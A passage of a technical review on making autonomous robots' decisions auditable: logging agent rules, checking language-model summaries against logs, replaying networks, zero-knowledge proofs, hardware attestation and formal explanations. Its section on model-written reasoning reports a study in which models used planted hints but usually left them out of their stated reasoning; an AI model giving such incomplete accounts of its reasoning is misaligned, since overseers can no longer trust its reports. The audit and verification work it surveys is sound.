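- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann, whose office also has coffee, is out.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If someone asks why the system didn't get a colleague's card instead, the only two factors left are that it has its own card and prefers to use it.

In a study with human participants, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers and trusted the system more after reading them. But explanations in general had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) found evidence that giving only a single factor is not enough. These results concern preference and trust, which are poor guides to whether an explanation is truthful. For example,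 the hospital's report might well earn more trust than one that included entry 4.

A contrastive answer also needs information about the options the robot rejected. Entry 3 names only rule B, so the log doesn't show that rule A existed. Recording the rules that applied, as Koeman and colleagues do, would not help, because rule A didn't apply when the agent made its choice.

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, solve this by logging every rule in full when the agent loads it. Their method would answer "Why the lobby and not the corridor?" in four steps:

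1. Find the rule that produced the action, which is rule B.
2. Find a rule that would have produced the alternative, which is rule A. If there are several, choose the one whose conditions are most similar to rule B's.
3. List the conditions that rule A has and rule B lacks. The only one is a clear corridor.
4. Search backwards from the selection of rule B for the last event that made this condition false, which is entry 2.

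The choice in step 2 is a guess about which alternative the user has in mind, so the method might explain the wrong one. The method also doesn't cover cases where an earlier decision had already ruled out the alternative, which Davies and Esfandiari leave for later work.

If the conditions of both rules had held, the log would also need to record why the agent chose one over the other. Some agents take the first rule that applies, and for them the order of the rules is enough to explain the choice.

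### Explanation through dialogue

A user may be wrong about the robot's rules as well as what the robot perceived. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) describes a way for the user and the robot to compare their versions of a run until they find where they differ.

In their example, a Mars rover stays at a waypoint, and the user asks why it didn't move on at time 17. The rover asks why the user expected it to. The user cites a rule with three conditions: the rover is at the waypoint, it has the goal of reaching the next location, and the terrain is safe. The rover agrees with the first two but says the terrain stopped being safe at time 15. Asked why, it says it perceived this.

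Dennis and Oren prove three main results about these dialogues:

- Whenever a question or claim is open, the other side has a legal reply.
- Every dialogue ends. Each line of questioning either closes or moves to an earlier time, and it can't go back past time 0.
- If the two sides disagree about an action, some dialogue leads to the root cause, which is a rule that one side doesn't know, a difference in priorities or a difference in perception.

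The third result doesn't cover every dialogue, because some questions are about points on which both sides already agree. Dennis and Oren therefore add a strategy in which each side asks "why" whenever it can, but only about points of disagreement.

The proofs assume that both sides work out the consequences of the rules correctly, which a person may not do. In the implementation, a program played the human. Dennis and Oren chose their sample dialogues from a large number, many of which contained digressions. The approach also assumes that the robot's record is correct. If the record were wrong, the dialogue could persuade a user to give up a correct belief.

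### TRACE and the scoring of auditability

These methods work on agents with explicit rules, but many robots rely on neural networks. In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, Temel (2026) presents TRACE, a framework that adds four layers of record-keeping around such networks.

| Layer | What it records |
|---|---|
| Semantic Perception | Each detected object and the sensor data that support it |
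| Belief Reasoning | Inferences, such as "aisle blocked", with links to the objects behind them |
| Action Synthesis | The chosen action, the alternatives, the reason, and what would have changed the choice |
| Execution Verification | A time-stamped record of the decision and any difference between intended and actual behaviour |

TRACE scores the resulting log on three measures. Evidence traceability is the share of a decision's factors that have a documented link to sensor data. Temporal continuity is the share of the period that the record covers without gaps. Decision reconstructability is the share of decisions for which the log contains an action, the alternatives and a reason.

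Temel tested TRACE on a simulated warehouse robot, with 100 decisions in each of five scenarios. TRACE scored 98.6% for traceability, 99.0% for continuity and 98.1% for reconstructability. These measures check only whether the records exist, not whether the recorded reasons are faithful. For example, if a bug attached the reason "battery low" to every stop, the reconstructability score would stay the same.

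The figures are also weak evidence of how TRACE would perform on a real robot. The simulation damaged records at rates that Temel chose, including 2% for truncated reasons and 2.5% for missing information about what would have changed the choice. Together, these two faults would spoil about 4.5% of decisions, which fits Temel's count of 23 incomplete records in 500. But 23 in 500 would give a reconstructability score of 95.4%, not 98.1%. The much lower scores for rival methods are estimates, because Temel didn't run those methods.

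Some of the logged reasons can be tested. In one case, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away, and the log recorded that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. An investigator could rerun the decision software with the distance changed to 2 metres. If the software still chose to stop, the logged explanation would be wrong.

Temel estimates that recording this much takes 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes per robot per day. He suggests keeping every detail for 24 hours and then only summaries of routine decisions. If a summary dropped the rejected alternatives, nobody could answer a contrastive question about that decision a week later.

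### Summaries by language models

A language model can turn thousands of log entries into a readable page, but it may invent events or leave some out. The summary is easy to compare with the log it came from, unlike a neural network's account of its own reasoning.

Restricting a language model's input seems to improve its explanations. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models hallucinated far less when given a structured representation of an agent's behaviour than when given other encodings of the same observations. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), a logical reasoner supplies the content of a robot's explanation, and a language model makes it concise and conversational. The resulting explanations were clearer and shorter, and kept their meaning.

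Even a low error rate matters in a long report. If 2% of sentences were unsupported and the errors were independent, a 30-sentence report would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence. An investigator therefore needs a check on each sentence as well as a low average error rate.

One way to do this is to make the language model return every statement as a formal claim with the numbers of the entries that support it. An ordinary program can then test the claims against the log. For the hospital robot, the results might look like this:

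| Claim | Entries cited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot perceived a blocked corridor at 10:00:02 | 2 | Accepted |
| The robot entered the lobby at 10:00:06 | 5 | Accepted |
| The robot still believed the corridor was blocked at 10:00:06 | 2, 5 | Rejected because of entry 4 |

The third claim shows why the program has to replay every change in the robot's beliefs up to 10:00:06, rather than check only the cited entries. It also needs a complete log, because if the recorder had lost entry 4, the program would have accepted the false claim.

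To catch omissions, the program can find the entries relevant to the question and reject any report that doesn't cover them all. This check can't catch the omission of an entry that the definition of relevance leaves out, and the backward search described earlier would have missed entry 4.

The last step is to turn the accepted claims into sentences. Fixed templates produce predictable but stiff prose. A language model could write more fluently, but it could also change the meaning of a claim that has already passed the check, and a second model used to catch such changes could make mistakes too. A sensible compromise would be to give users the fluent version and investigators the template version, with the log entry numbers in both.

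## Proving which neural network produced a logged output

A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the label "person". It does this with a fixed sequence of calculations and a large set of learned numbers called weights. A network's reasons are hard to log faithfully, but mathematics can establish a narrower claim: this network, with these weights, gave this output on this input. In symbols:

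y = f(W, x)

Here x is the input, y is the logged output, W is the weights and f is the sequence of calculations.

The equation could settle a dispute after an accident over which network produced the logged output. If the manufacturer had since improved its network, it might run the same evidence through the new version, which detects the victim, and present the result as the robot's original output. The equation doesn't explain why the network gave its output or show that the output was right.

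### Replaying the network

The most direct check is to run the network again. The recorder stores each input and output. An investigator loads the same weights, feeds in the logged input and compares the new output with the logged one. The robot needs storage but no extra computation, and the investigator has to trust the logged input and the computer that reruns the network.

The log must contain the exact input the network received. If the recorder saves a compressed image but the network received the original, rerunning the network on the saved image may give a different output. The robot could avoid this by compressing each image first and giving the network the decompressed version. If the network's output also depends on a memory of earlier images, the investigator needs the contents of that memory, or every image since it was last empty.

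Even with the right input, rerunning the network may not reproduce the logged output exactly. Most networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A network performs millions or billions of additions, and different processors group them differently.

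Servers complicate this further by processing several users' requests together in a batch, because the batch size can change the order of additions. *11th September 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes a finding by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that changing batch sizes are the main reason language models give different outputs to the same request. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs, although it always chose the most likely next word.

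Engineers have since made exact reruns much faster. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and got 1,000 identical outputs from a smaller model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead was about 61.5%, which the SGLang team then cut to about 34%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports repeatable matrix calculations at 95–98% of the usual speed, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large language model that uses such routines throughout with minimal slowdown.

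However, an investigator's computer may differ from the robot's. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, getting the same result every time on one machine, from bitwise reproducibility, getting exactly the same result on different hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a way to get identical results on different types of graphics processor (GPU), provided each performs standard 32-bit arithmetic correctly.

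A robot's vision network is often easier to replay than a language model on a shared server, because it can process one image at a time and use whole numbers. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) tested a small vision network on four cheap Raspberry Pi computers. With floating-point numbers, switching to a different set of arithmetic routines on the same computer changed the exact output for all 1,000 images but none of the predicted labels. With 8-bit whole numbers, the outputs were identical on all four computers and with both sets of routines.

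Two larger networks also gave identical 8-bit results on two different boards, and the researchers proved why. Each product of an input and a weight is at most 16,256 in size, and these networks add at most 2,048 products at a time, so no total exceeds about 33 million. The processor can hold totals up to about 2.1 billion, so the sums are exact in any order of addition. But some x86 processors, the type in most PCs, cap intermediate sums at 32,767. An investigator who used one could get a mismatch even if the robot's log was correct.

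Converting a network to 8 bits can also change its outputs. For the two larger networks, the 8-bit versions' outputs differed from those of the floating-point versions on 6.8% and 8.0% of the images. The investigator must therefore replay the version the robot used.

### Telling noise from a different network

When an exact rerun isn't possible, the investigator has to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate. Researchers have developed tests for this with language models.

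*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares values from inside the network in the original run with those in a rerun. Rounding affects small values most, so the method records the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer once every 32 tokens, packed into 258 bytes. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. With 16-bit numbers, a rerun fails the test if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the values with matching exponents have a mean difference above 10 units or a median difference above 8. In the experiments, this test detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms across different GPUs.

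Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds misses smaller changes, such as storing the weights with fewer bits. Their method, Token-DiFR, sets its threshold using honest runs on approved hardware. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the checker reuses the random seed from the original run. It then scores each possible token, and the token with the highest score should match the one in the log.

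Suppose a robot's log contains the output "slow", but rerunning the claimed model gives "slow" a score of 7.29 and "stop" a score of 7.31. The gap of 0.02 is probably noise, but a gap of 3 would suggest that a different model produced the output. Averaging such gaps over 300 tokens separated honest runs almost perfectly from runs with 4-bit weights. Smaller changes were sometimes hard to detect when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs.

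One token rarely gives enough evidence to tell whether the claimed model produced it, so Token-DiFR is better at detecting that a robot used the wrong model all week than that somebody forged one decision to brake. A related method by the same researchers needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but the robot has to record compressed internal values as it runs.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

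To replay the computation, the investigator needs the weights and the image. A manufacturer may consider its weights a trade secret, and a family may not want to hand over pictures of its kitchen. With a zero-knowledge proof, the manufacturer can prove that the logged output y equals f(W, x) without revealing the weights W or the image x.

The manufacturer's software, called the prover, first turns the network into equations about whole numbers. Consider a single artificial neuron that multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. Its equations could be:

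- s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂
- y = b × s, where b is 0 or 1
- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s

If the inputs are 5 and 4 and the weights are 3 and −2, then s is 7. Only b = 1 satisfies the conditions, so y must be 7. If s were −3, only b = 0 would work, and y would be 0.

Checking millions of such equations one by one would be slow and would reveal the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that most provers for large language models use a protocol called sumcheck, which replaces a long sum with a few random tests. Suppose the prover claims that four hidden numbers (1, 2, 3 and 5) add up to 11.

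1. The prover writes the numbers as values of a formula, h(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b + ab, where a and b are each 0 or 1. It commits to this formula, so it can't change it later.
2. The prover adds h(a, 0) and h(a, 1) and sends the result, 3 + 5a. The verifier checks that the values for a = 0 and a = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
3. The verifier picks a random value for a, such as 4, which gives 23. The prover then sends h(4, b) = 9 + 5b. The values for b = 0 and b = 1 are 9 and 14, which add up to 23 as they should.
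4. The verifier picks a random value for b, such as 6, which gives 39. It asks the prover to open the commitment at h(4, 6), which is also 39, so it accepts the claim.

A prover that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in step 2, such as 4 + 4a, which matches the true formula only at a = 1. In real systems, the verifier picks its random values from an enormous range, so the cheat would almost certainly fail by step 4. Real provers also add random masks to hide the weights. A sum of a million terms takes only about 20 rounds.

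Generating a proof still takes far longer than running the network. Xia and colleagues point out that AI chips are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs may need 256-bit numbers, and that the prover has to account for every intermediate value. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) divides each proof into linked parts and computes them in parallel, which cut the proving time for VGG16, a vision network, from 67 to 20.6 seconds. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a survey of published results by the company noze, gives figures for other systems.

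| Network | Proving time | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (vision) | 9.8 seconds per image | 192-core server | Sanjaya and colleagues, 2026 |
| VGG16 (vision) | 20.6 seconds per image | 192-core server | Sanjaya and colleagues, 2026 |
| VGG-16, on images of 32 × 32 pixels | 2.2 seconds per image | One processor core | Preprint from 2025, cited by noze |
| GPT-2 (language) | 30.6 seconds for 64 tokens | 192-core server | Sanjaya and colleagues, 2026 |
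| Language model with 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | zkLLM, 2024, cited by Xia and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 (language), 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second | One H100 GPU | Attestable, 2026, cited by noze |

The conditions differ too much for a direct comparison. Attestable's figure is by far the fastest for a large model, but noze notes that the company gives neither the total proving time nor the memory required. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), proofs for the largest models still need research before they are practical.

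Checking a proof is fast, and took under three milliseconds for the vision networks. The verifier has to trust the cryptography, the checking program and the translation of the network into equations. The proof must also be linked to the logged input, or the manufacturer could prove a correct result for a different image. *ZK-SenseLM* (2025) describes a design in which the proof covers a hash of the approved weights, a commitment derived from the input, the time window and the resulting action. Provers also typically convert networks to whole-number arithmetic, so unless the robot uses the same converted version, the proof will be about a network that the robot never ran.

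### A signed statement from the robot's processor

Replays and zero-knowledge proofs show what a network outputs for a given input, but anyone with the weights could calculate that output after the accident. Hardware attestation provides evidence that the robot's own processor did the calculation at the time. A protected part of the chip identifies the program and weights, guards the run against interference, and signs the result with a secret key.

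In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) built a system to prove which neural network produced an output. It runs on a microcontroller (a small, cheap processor) with a camera. Each request includes a counter so that nobody can reuse an old result. Protected code locks the vision program's memory before the program reads the camera and runs the network. The protected code then signs the output together with the identities of the program and the weights. An investigator can check the signature without seeing the image.

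Protecting the run added 0.83 milliseconds to a 1.16-second calculation, and signing took another 230 milliseconds. The protected code is 1,523 lines long, and including the vision program would have raised this to 34,865 lines.

Investigators have to trust the chip's maker and assume that the protected code has no bugs. Kiri and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip to cause errors or working out its secrets from side effects like power use. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the guarantee for its H100 GPU, according to noze. Physical attacks are a bigger problem for a robot than for a server in a guarded building, because the owner can take the robot apart.

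VECODI also relies on the model's provider to write a vision program that reads the camera correctly. After an accident, that provider may be the manufacturer under investigation, so the investigator would need to inspect the program as well as the signature.

### Committing to weights that change

With any of these methods, the log has to identify the weights. A 32-byte hash is enough, and it prevents the manufacturer from substituting other weights later. The hash doesn't prove that the robot used those weights. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, so somebody has to keep a copy of them.

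A robot that keeps learning needs a new hash after every update. ResNet50V2, one of the vision networks that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested, has 25.6 million weights, or about 26 megabytes at 8 bits each. If the robot learned once a night and saved a copy of the weights each time, the copies would take about 9 gigabytes a year. If it learned from ten images a second and saved a copy after each image, they would take 22 terabytes a day.

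One solution is to keep the main network fixed and train only a small add-on, so each saved copy contains only the add-on. Another is to save the full weights once a night and log the data the robot learns from, so an investigator can recompute any version in between. The second method works only if the training is exactly reproducible. *OPEN-1B* shows that this is possible for at least one language model by providing tools for checking any step of the model's initial training on ordinary hardware.

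Zero-knowledge proofs need a special commitment that takes longer to compute than a hash. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times of 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. If the time is proportional to the number of weights, ResNet50V2 would need three to four seconds. That would be acceptable once a night but too slow after every image.

### A budget for one camera

Suppose a robot's camera takes ten images a second, and the robot runs the 8-bit version of ResNet50V2 on each one. An image has 224 × 224 pixels with three bytes per pixel, or 150,528 bytes. The recorder stores about 1.5 megabytes a second, or 130 gigabytes a day, and would fill a one-terabyte drive in just over a week. The time, label and hashes might add 200 bytes per image, which is negligible.

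On a Raspberry Pi 5, this network takes 29.5 milliseconds per image, so replaying a whole day would take about seven hours. No published proving times exist for this network, but the 20.6 seconds for VGG16 is a rough guide. At that speed, keeping up with one camera would take 206 servers with 192 cores each, running constantly. Each proof would be about a megabyte, seven times the size of the image.

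| Method | Cost while the robot runs | Cost of checking the last minute before an accident (600 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1.5 megabytes of storage per second | 18 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 5 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 1.5 megabytes of storage per second, if the manufacturer computes the proofs later | 3.4 hours on a 192-core server |
| Attestation | 0.23 seconds per signature on VECODI's chip | Checking the signatures |
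| Weight commitment | One 32-byte hash for each version of the weights | Hashing the saved weights once |

VECODI's chip could not sign ten results a second individually, but it could sign one Merkle root a second that covered all ten. The robot would need a faster chip anyway, because VECODI's is too slow to run this network.

A robot that decides many times a second can therefore log its inputs, commit to its weights and sign its results in groups. Investigators can then replay any period they choose. Zero-knowledge proofs are practical only for selected images, and are worth computing mainly when the weights or images must stay secret. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) proposes a similar combination for language models on servers, with attestation for speed and random zero-knowledge checks in case the hardware is compromised.

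For routine audits, the operator must not know which images the auditor will check until the recorder has committed to the outputs. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) uses this kind of unpredictable sampling to discourage cheating by those whose computers run its language model. If 1% of a robot's logged outputs came from the wrong network, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Proving all 300 would take about 1.7 hours at the VGG16 speed. But if somebody had forged just one of the day's 864,000 outputs, the sample would have a 1 in 2,880 chance of including it. After an accident, investigators should check the images from the relevant moments instead of a random sample.

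## Why a neural network's reasons are hard to log faithfully

An investigator who replays a neural network can confirm that it labelled an image "person", but can't tell why it did. With a BDI agent, the reason is the rule that fired, so a specification can require the log to record that rule, and anyone with the trace can check whether an entry names the right rule.

A recorder with enough storage could log everything that produced a neural network's output: the input, the weights and often millions of intermediate numbers. That log would be sound and complete, but nobody could read a reason from it, because no step of the calculation serves as a rule.

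A specification for logging a neural network's reasons needs a function, E, that takes the network's input and weights and returns a reason. Engineers could choose any E and prove that the log holds exactly what E returns, but the proof would not show whether E returns what actually produced the decision.

Researchers have not agreed on a suitable E. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) lists how to specify "black box" models among the open problems for autonomous systems, and notes that official guidance calls for explanations without specifying what an explanation is or how to construct one. Existing research suggests three things that E could return: the inputs that determined the output, the part of the network that computed it, or the model's own written reasoning.

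### Inputs that settle the output

A set of inputs is a sufficient explanation if fixing them guarantees the label, however the other inputs vary within a stated range. Let x be the original input, S the set of fixed inputs and ε the range. Then S is sufficient if, for every x′ that agrees with x on S and differs from it by at most ε elsewhere:

label(f(W, x′)) = label(f(W, x))

The set is minimal if removing any one input from it breaks the guarantee. Researchers also call these sets abductive explanations.

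A small network shows how to find one. Suppose it decides whether a robot stops, using three inputs between 0 and 1: how near an object is (n), how much it is moving (m) and how warm it is (w). It has two neurons, which replace negative totals with zero:

- h₁ = max(0, 2n + m − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, m + 2w − 1)

The robot stops if h₁ + h₂ is at least 1. When a person walks right up to it, all three inputs are 1, each neuron outputs 2, and the robot stops.

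To find a minimal explanation, a program frees one input at a time and checks whether the robot would still stop for every combination of freed input values between 0 and 1. In this network, raising an input never lowers the total, so the worst case is always when all the freed inputs are 0.

| Input to free | Inputs still fixed at 1 | Lowest h₁ + h₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | m and w | 0 + 2 = 2 | The robot still stops, so n can stay free |
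| m | w | 0 + 1 = 1 | The robot still stops, so m can stay free |
| w | None | 0 + 0 = 0 | The robot might drive on, so w has to be fixed |

The program would log that the robot stopped because the object was warm. If it had tried the inputs in the opposite order, it would have logged that the robot stopped because the object was near, and the proof would have been equally valid. Both neurons contributed equally in the actual run. A logging specification would therefore have to fix the search order or require every minimal explanation, and a large network may have very many of these.

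The range over which inputs can change matters as much as the order. If each input could change by at most 0.2, the total could not fall below 2.8 even with all three inputs free. The minimal explanation would then be the empty set, and the log would give no reason for stopping. So the better a network resists small changes, the more often this method returns an empty explanation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates its averages only from images where a small change could alter the label.

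They use a range of 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness. A proof within such a range covers faint noise. An investigator is more likely to ask whether the robot would have stopped if the person had not been there, which the proof doesn't cover. The investigator could erase the person from the image and rerun the network, which would give a definite result, but only for that edited image.

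### What the proofs cost

The worst case was easy to find in the robot example because raising an input never lowered the total. Most networks lack this property. Each neuron of this kind is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try.

Verifiers calculate bounds instead of trying them all. With w fixed at 1 and the other inputs free, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 1 and 2, so the total is at least 1 and the robot must stop. If the bounds are too loose to settle a question, the verifier splits it into two cases, for example with a certain neuron on or off, and calculates tighter bounds for each. This can still take a very long time.

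A one-at-a-time search also requires a separate verifier query for each input. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network returns a range of outputs that always contains the original network's output, so any explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check fails, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

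This cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. Bassan and colleagues also tested two popular methods that use sampling instead of proof. One of them, Anchors, took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the everyday objects. A recorder that used Anchors would mostly store explanations that don't guarantee the output.

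FAME frees many inputs at once. It calculates how much each input could contribute to changing the label, then frees a group whose combined contribution is too small to change it. Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, the best earlier program, on four small networks.

| Network | Inputs in explanation, VeriX+ | Time, VeriX+ | Inputs in explanation, FAME | Time, FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
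| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 seconds | 225 | 8.8 seconds |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 seconds | 122 | 5.6 seconds |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 seconds | 333 | 5.3 seconds |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 seconds | 322 | 7.4 seconds |

FAME was faster every time, though its explanations are not guaranteed to be minimal and one was larger than VeriX+'s. The first network in the table has only 30 neurons, yet its explanations contain an average of 225 of the image's 784 pixels (29%). A list that long is hard to read as a reason, although it could show that the network relied on the edge of the picture instead of the object in it.

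On a somewhat deeper network with residual connections, which let data skip layers, the exact method consistently ran out of time or memory. FAME finished, but its main search took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. At that speed, explaining 600 images from the last minute before an accident would take about 13 days.

### How large a network the verifiers can handle

An annual competition tracks the progress of neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that 13 tools competed on 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The largest network was a version of VGG16 with 138 million weights, but only 18 questions were about it. Most of the other networks had fewer than 10 million weights.

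Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The two transformers in the main vision transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 weights, so a language model with 31 billion is about 400,000 times as large. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the benchmark's designers deliberately made these networks shallow and narrow. The networks have two or three layers and label only about 60% of images correctly.

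α,β-CROWN, which won in both 2025 and 2026, answered 2,575 questions in the 2025 main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. But each question is a single check, and an explanation needs many. In the camera example, ResNet50V2's input image has 50,176 pixels. If a program freed them one at a time and each check took 100 seconds, the competition's limit for the vision transformers, one explanation could take 58 days.

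The verifier is also part of the trusted base. In 2025, three tools gave 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. SobolBox gave 55 of these, and its developer describes its claims that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound" because they rest on sampling. Vibecheck, which took second place in 2026, was built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to test. An investigator would therefore want a second verifier to confirm such a claim, or a proof that a separate program can check.

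Rounding is another problem. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine but not on another, because the network's outputs differed. For 2026, the organisers checked every counterexample with the same version of the software that runs the networks. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't make them independent of the software. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a robot's processor rounds, so a proof about an explanation might not hold on the robot when a decision is close. A verifier that modelled the exact whole-number arithmetic of an 8-bit network would avoid this.

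### Circuits that match the network

Interpretability researchers look for reasons inside the network. They try to identify features, which are patterns of internal activity that occur in response to something recognisable, such as wheels. They also look for circuits, which are parts of the network that work together on a task. A log could then record which circuit produced the label "person".

To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually replace the activity of everything outside it with fixed values, which they call patching, and see whether the output stays about the same. They do this for a sample of inputs, so the circuit might fail on others. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove instead that a circuit matches the network throughout a region of inputs. For a circuit C and a permitted difference δ, the requirement for every input z in the region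 is:

‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ

Here f_C is the network with everything outside C patched, and the bars denote the distance between the two outputs. The method resembles the two-copy check for logs. A verifier takes the full network and the circuit and searches for an input on which their outputs differ by more than δ.

Fixing the patched parts at a value such as zero can distort the result, because that value might never occur there in the real network. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee, which holds for any values the patched parts could take on inputs from the region. They tested their methods on vision networks of the kind used in verification research, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier. Unlike their certified circuits, circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after even a tiny change to the input.

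Several different circuits can match the same network. In an example by Hadad and colleagues, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- v₁ returns x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both return x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both return 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise.
- v₆ always returns 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts return 1. v₂ and v₃ cancel out, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂. At least three circuits give the same output.

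| Circuit | Can it be smaller? |
|---|---|
| v₁, v₂ and v₃ | Removing any one part breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not |
| v₂ and v₄ | No part or group of parts can be removed |
| v₁ | It is the smallest possible |

The circuit v₁ copies x₂, while the circuit made of v₂ and v₄ computes x₂ from x₁ and a comparison. The two circuits give different explanations of the network's output, yet both match that output on every input. Choosing the smallest circuit would settle what to log, but it wouldn't show that the network relied on it more than on the other.

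Finding small circuits also takes a lot of computation. A search that guarantees no single part can be removed from the final circuit may need a number of verifier checks proportional to the square of the number of parts in the network. For a network with 1,000 parts, that could mean about a million checks.

The proof also doesn't show what a circuit should be called. Suppose a verifier shows that a certain circuit matches the network's "person" output near a given image. An engineer still has to decide what the circuit detects, typically by looking at images that activate it. If all those images show people standing up, the engineer might label it "person" when "upright shape" would be more accurate. A log entry that gave only the circuit's number would be provable, but readers would need the unproven label to understand it.

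### Reasons the model writes itself

Some robots use models that reason in words before they choose an action. The text is easy to log, and a user can read it without help. But an accurate log proves only that the model wrote the text. The text is a faithful reason only if it includes the evidence that influenced the decision and if the text itself influenced the action.

Researchers at Anthropic tested the first condition in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that gave away an answer. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, which showed that it had used the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

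Those models are now old, and the percentages don't carry over to newer ones. But they show how little an investigator could learn from an omission if a robot behaved similarly. Suppose a robot relies on a certain cue in half of its decisions, mentions it in a quarter of those, and never mentions it otherwise. If the text omits the cue, the chance that the robot relied on it falls only from 50% to 43%. A manufacturer would have to measure how often the exact model in its robot mentions the cues it relies on, and the result would cover only the kinds of cue that the testers planted.

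An engineer can test the second condition by changing the text and keeping the image. Suppose the robot sees a person, writes "person ahead, so stop" and stops. The engineer replaces the sentence with "path clear, so drive on" and lets the model choose again. If the robot still stops, the text did not control the action. If it drives on, the text did control the action, but the original sentence could still have misdescribed why the model wrote "stop".

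A designer can guarantee the link between text and action by having separate software choose the action from the text, without access to the image. Free text could still carry information that a reader would miss, for example if "halt" led to harder braking than "stop". Limiting the model to a short list of commands with fixed meanings would prevent this. The text would then work much like the beliefs of a BDI agent. The recorder could log the rule that turned the text into an action, but the step from image to text would remain unexplained.

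### "Pedestrian" has no definition in pixels

Even a complete account of how a network reached its output would not show that the output was right. For some networks, engineers can define what a right output is. ACAS Xu, one of the competition's benchmarks, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write requirements about aircraft directly in terms of those inputs.

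A camera gives a network thousands of brightness values, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Such a formula would be a perfect detector, and the robot wouldn't need the network. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* therefore lists "avoid collisions with pedestrians" among the properties that are difficult even to define, and calls for new specification languages that can describe when a vision system is correct.

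In the meantime, engineers verify substitutes, most commonly that the network's label stays the same for all images close to one that a person has labelled. This property is precise but covers very little. In MetaRoom, a competition benchmark for indoor robots, the label has to stay the same when the camera moves by about 0.00001 metres. A robot travelling at one metre per second and taking ten images a second moves 10 centimetres between images, which is 10,000 times as far.

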